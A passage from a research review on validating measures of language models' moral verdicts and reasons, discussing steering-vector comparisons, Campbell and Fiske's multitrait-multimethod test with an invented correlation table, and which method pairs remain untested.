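Im and Li later compared four ways of building a steering vector, using seven behaviours and a model of the same size. The method of Panickssery and colleagues had the largest effect on all seven behaviours in multiple-choice questions, but on only four in open answers. A classifier-based method had the largest effect on the other three. For accepting correction, it shifted the rating of open answers by 7.58 points, compared with 2.28 for the method of Panickssery and colleagues.

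Some of this difference may come from the steering rather than the measures, because Im and Li didn't steer the model in exactly the same way for both tests. They tuned the strength of each vector for the multiple-choice test but used a fixed strength for open answers. They also built the vectors for open answers from written responses instead of option letters.

Most of the behaviours in these two studies have little to do with moral theory. The steering experiments of Xu and Sun, who scored written answers, and Shi, who measured log-odds, are more closely related to it. But they used different models and different vectors, so they can't show whether the two measures would have changed together. Testing this by applying both measures to one steered model would take little effort if the steering worked. If it didn't, the model could be instructed to argue from one theory instead.

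### Campbell and Fiske's test

Agreement between two measures isn't enough to show that they measure the intended property. Longer answers might get higher scores from both, for example. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter test, which requires at least two traits and at least two methods of measuring each. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts it to 56 AI benchmarks by comparing how they rank models. The original test has three main conditions:

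- Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree.
- They should agree more than different methods of measuring different traits do.
- They should also agree more than one method does when it measures different traits.

The third condition is usually the hardest to meet, because a method can influence all the scores it produces. In this invented example, the traits are how utilitarian a model's verdicts are and how utilitarian its reasons are. One method has a judge rate written answers, and the other has the model choose from fixed lists of verdicts and reasons. The figures are correlations across models, with each measure's reliability in brackets.

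| | Verdicts, judge | Reasons, judge | Verdicts, choice | Reasons, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts, judge | (0.90) | | | |
| Reasons, judge | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Verdicts, choice | 0.50 | 0.15 | (0.95) | |
| Reasons, choice | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | (0.80) |

The two methods correlate at 0.50 for verdicts and 0.45 for reasons, which meets the first condition. Both figures are well above 0.15 and 0.20, so the second condition holds too. But the judge's ratings of verdicts and reasons correlate at 0.60, and the two kinds of choice at 0.55, so the measures fail the third condition. The verdict may be influencing the judge's ratings of the reasons, and some models may favour the first option whatever the question. Neither problem would be visible from the 0.50 and 0.45 alone.

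The reliabilities should be the highest figures in the table, as *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) notes when it applies the test to ergonomics. The traits must also be distinct. Verdicts and reasons are related in cases where the theories conflict, so not all of the correlation between them comes from the method.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) shows that the test can be hard to pass. It measures six personality traits in simulated people, partly by having a judge score open-ended answers. Different methods of measuring the same trait correlated at 0.73 on average, and 99% of 360 comparisons met the first condition, but only 79% met the second, 71% the third and 68% all three. The hardest traits to tell apart were creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which are closely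 related.

Other measures disagree even when they are meant to score the same trait. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two automatic ways of scoring psychological traits from text. Scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, about as low as scores for different traits. Using only one of the methods would not have revealed this disagreement.

### The table that a study would fill in

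A study of moral answers could measure both verdicts and reasons with human readers, a language-model judge, forced choice and answer probabilities. Forced choice can measure reasons if the tested model picks from a list of justifications, as Wheeler and Laham's human participants did. The table shows the evidence on whether each pair of methods agrees. "Empty" means that no published study appears to have compared the two methods on moral answers.

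| Methods compared | Verdicts | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers and judge | Empty | 64 answers from two models (Samway and colleagues) |
| Judge and forced choice | Good agreement after averaging opposite wordings (Huang) | Empty |
| Judge and answer probabilities | One model, in conflicts between avoiding harm and an assigned goal (Jaipersaud and Creager) | Empty |
| Human readers and forced choice | Empty | Empty |
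| Human readers and answer probabilities | Empty | Empty |
| Forced choice and answer probabilities | Empty | Empty |

The last row matters least for verdicts, because a model's choices over many runs must agree with its answer probabilities unless it reasons first or begins its answer with other words.

The larger gap is in the column for reasons, where the only entry covers two models. The full design has eight scores for each model, which gives 28 correlations between pairs of scores. The table covers the 12 that compare two methods on the same trait. Samway and colleagues' −0.166 would be one of the other 16, since it compares verdicts from forced choices with reasons from a judge, but it would need recalculating on the unequal dilemmas.

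The number of models limits the precision of all these correlations, however many answers each model gives. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.85, and with 60 models the interval is 0.54 to 0.81. Closely related models add less information than unrelated ones, so a good sample would include models from many developers.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their own personalities with ratings of 2,500 of their open responses. No judge rates a model from the judge's own provider. A study of moral answers could adopt the same rule, give every method the same dilemmas, and have people read a random sample of answers from every model.
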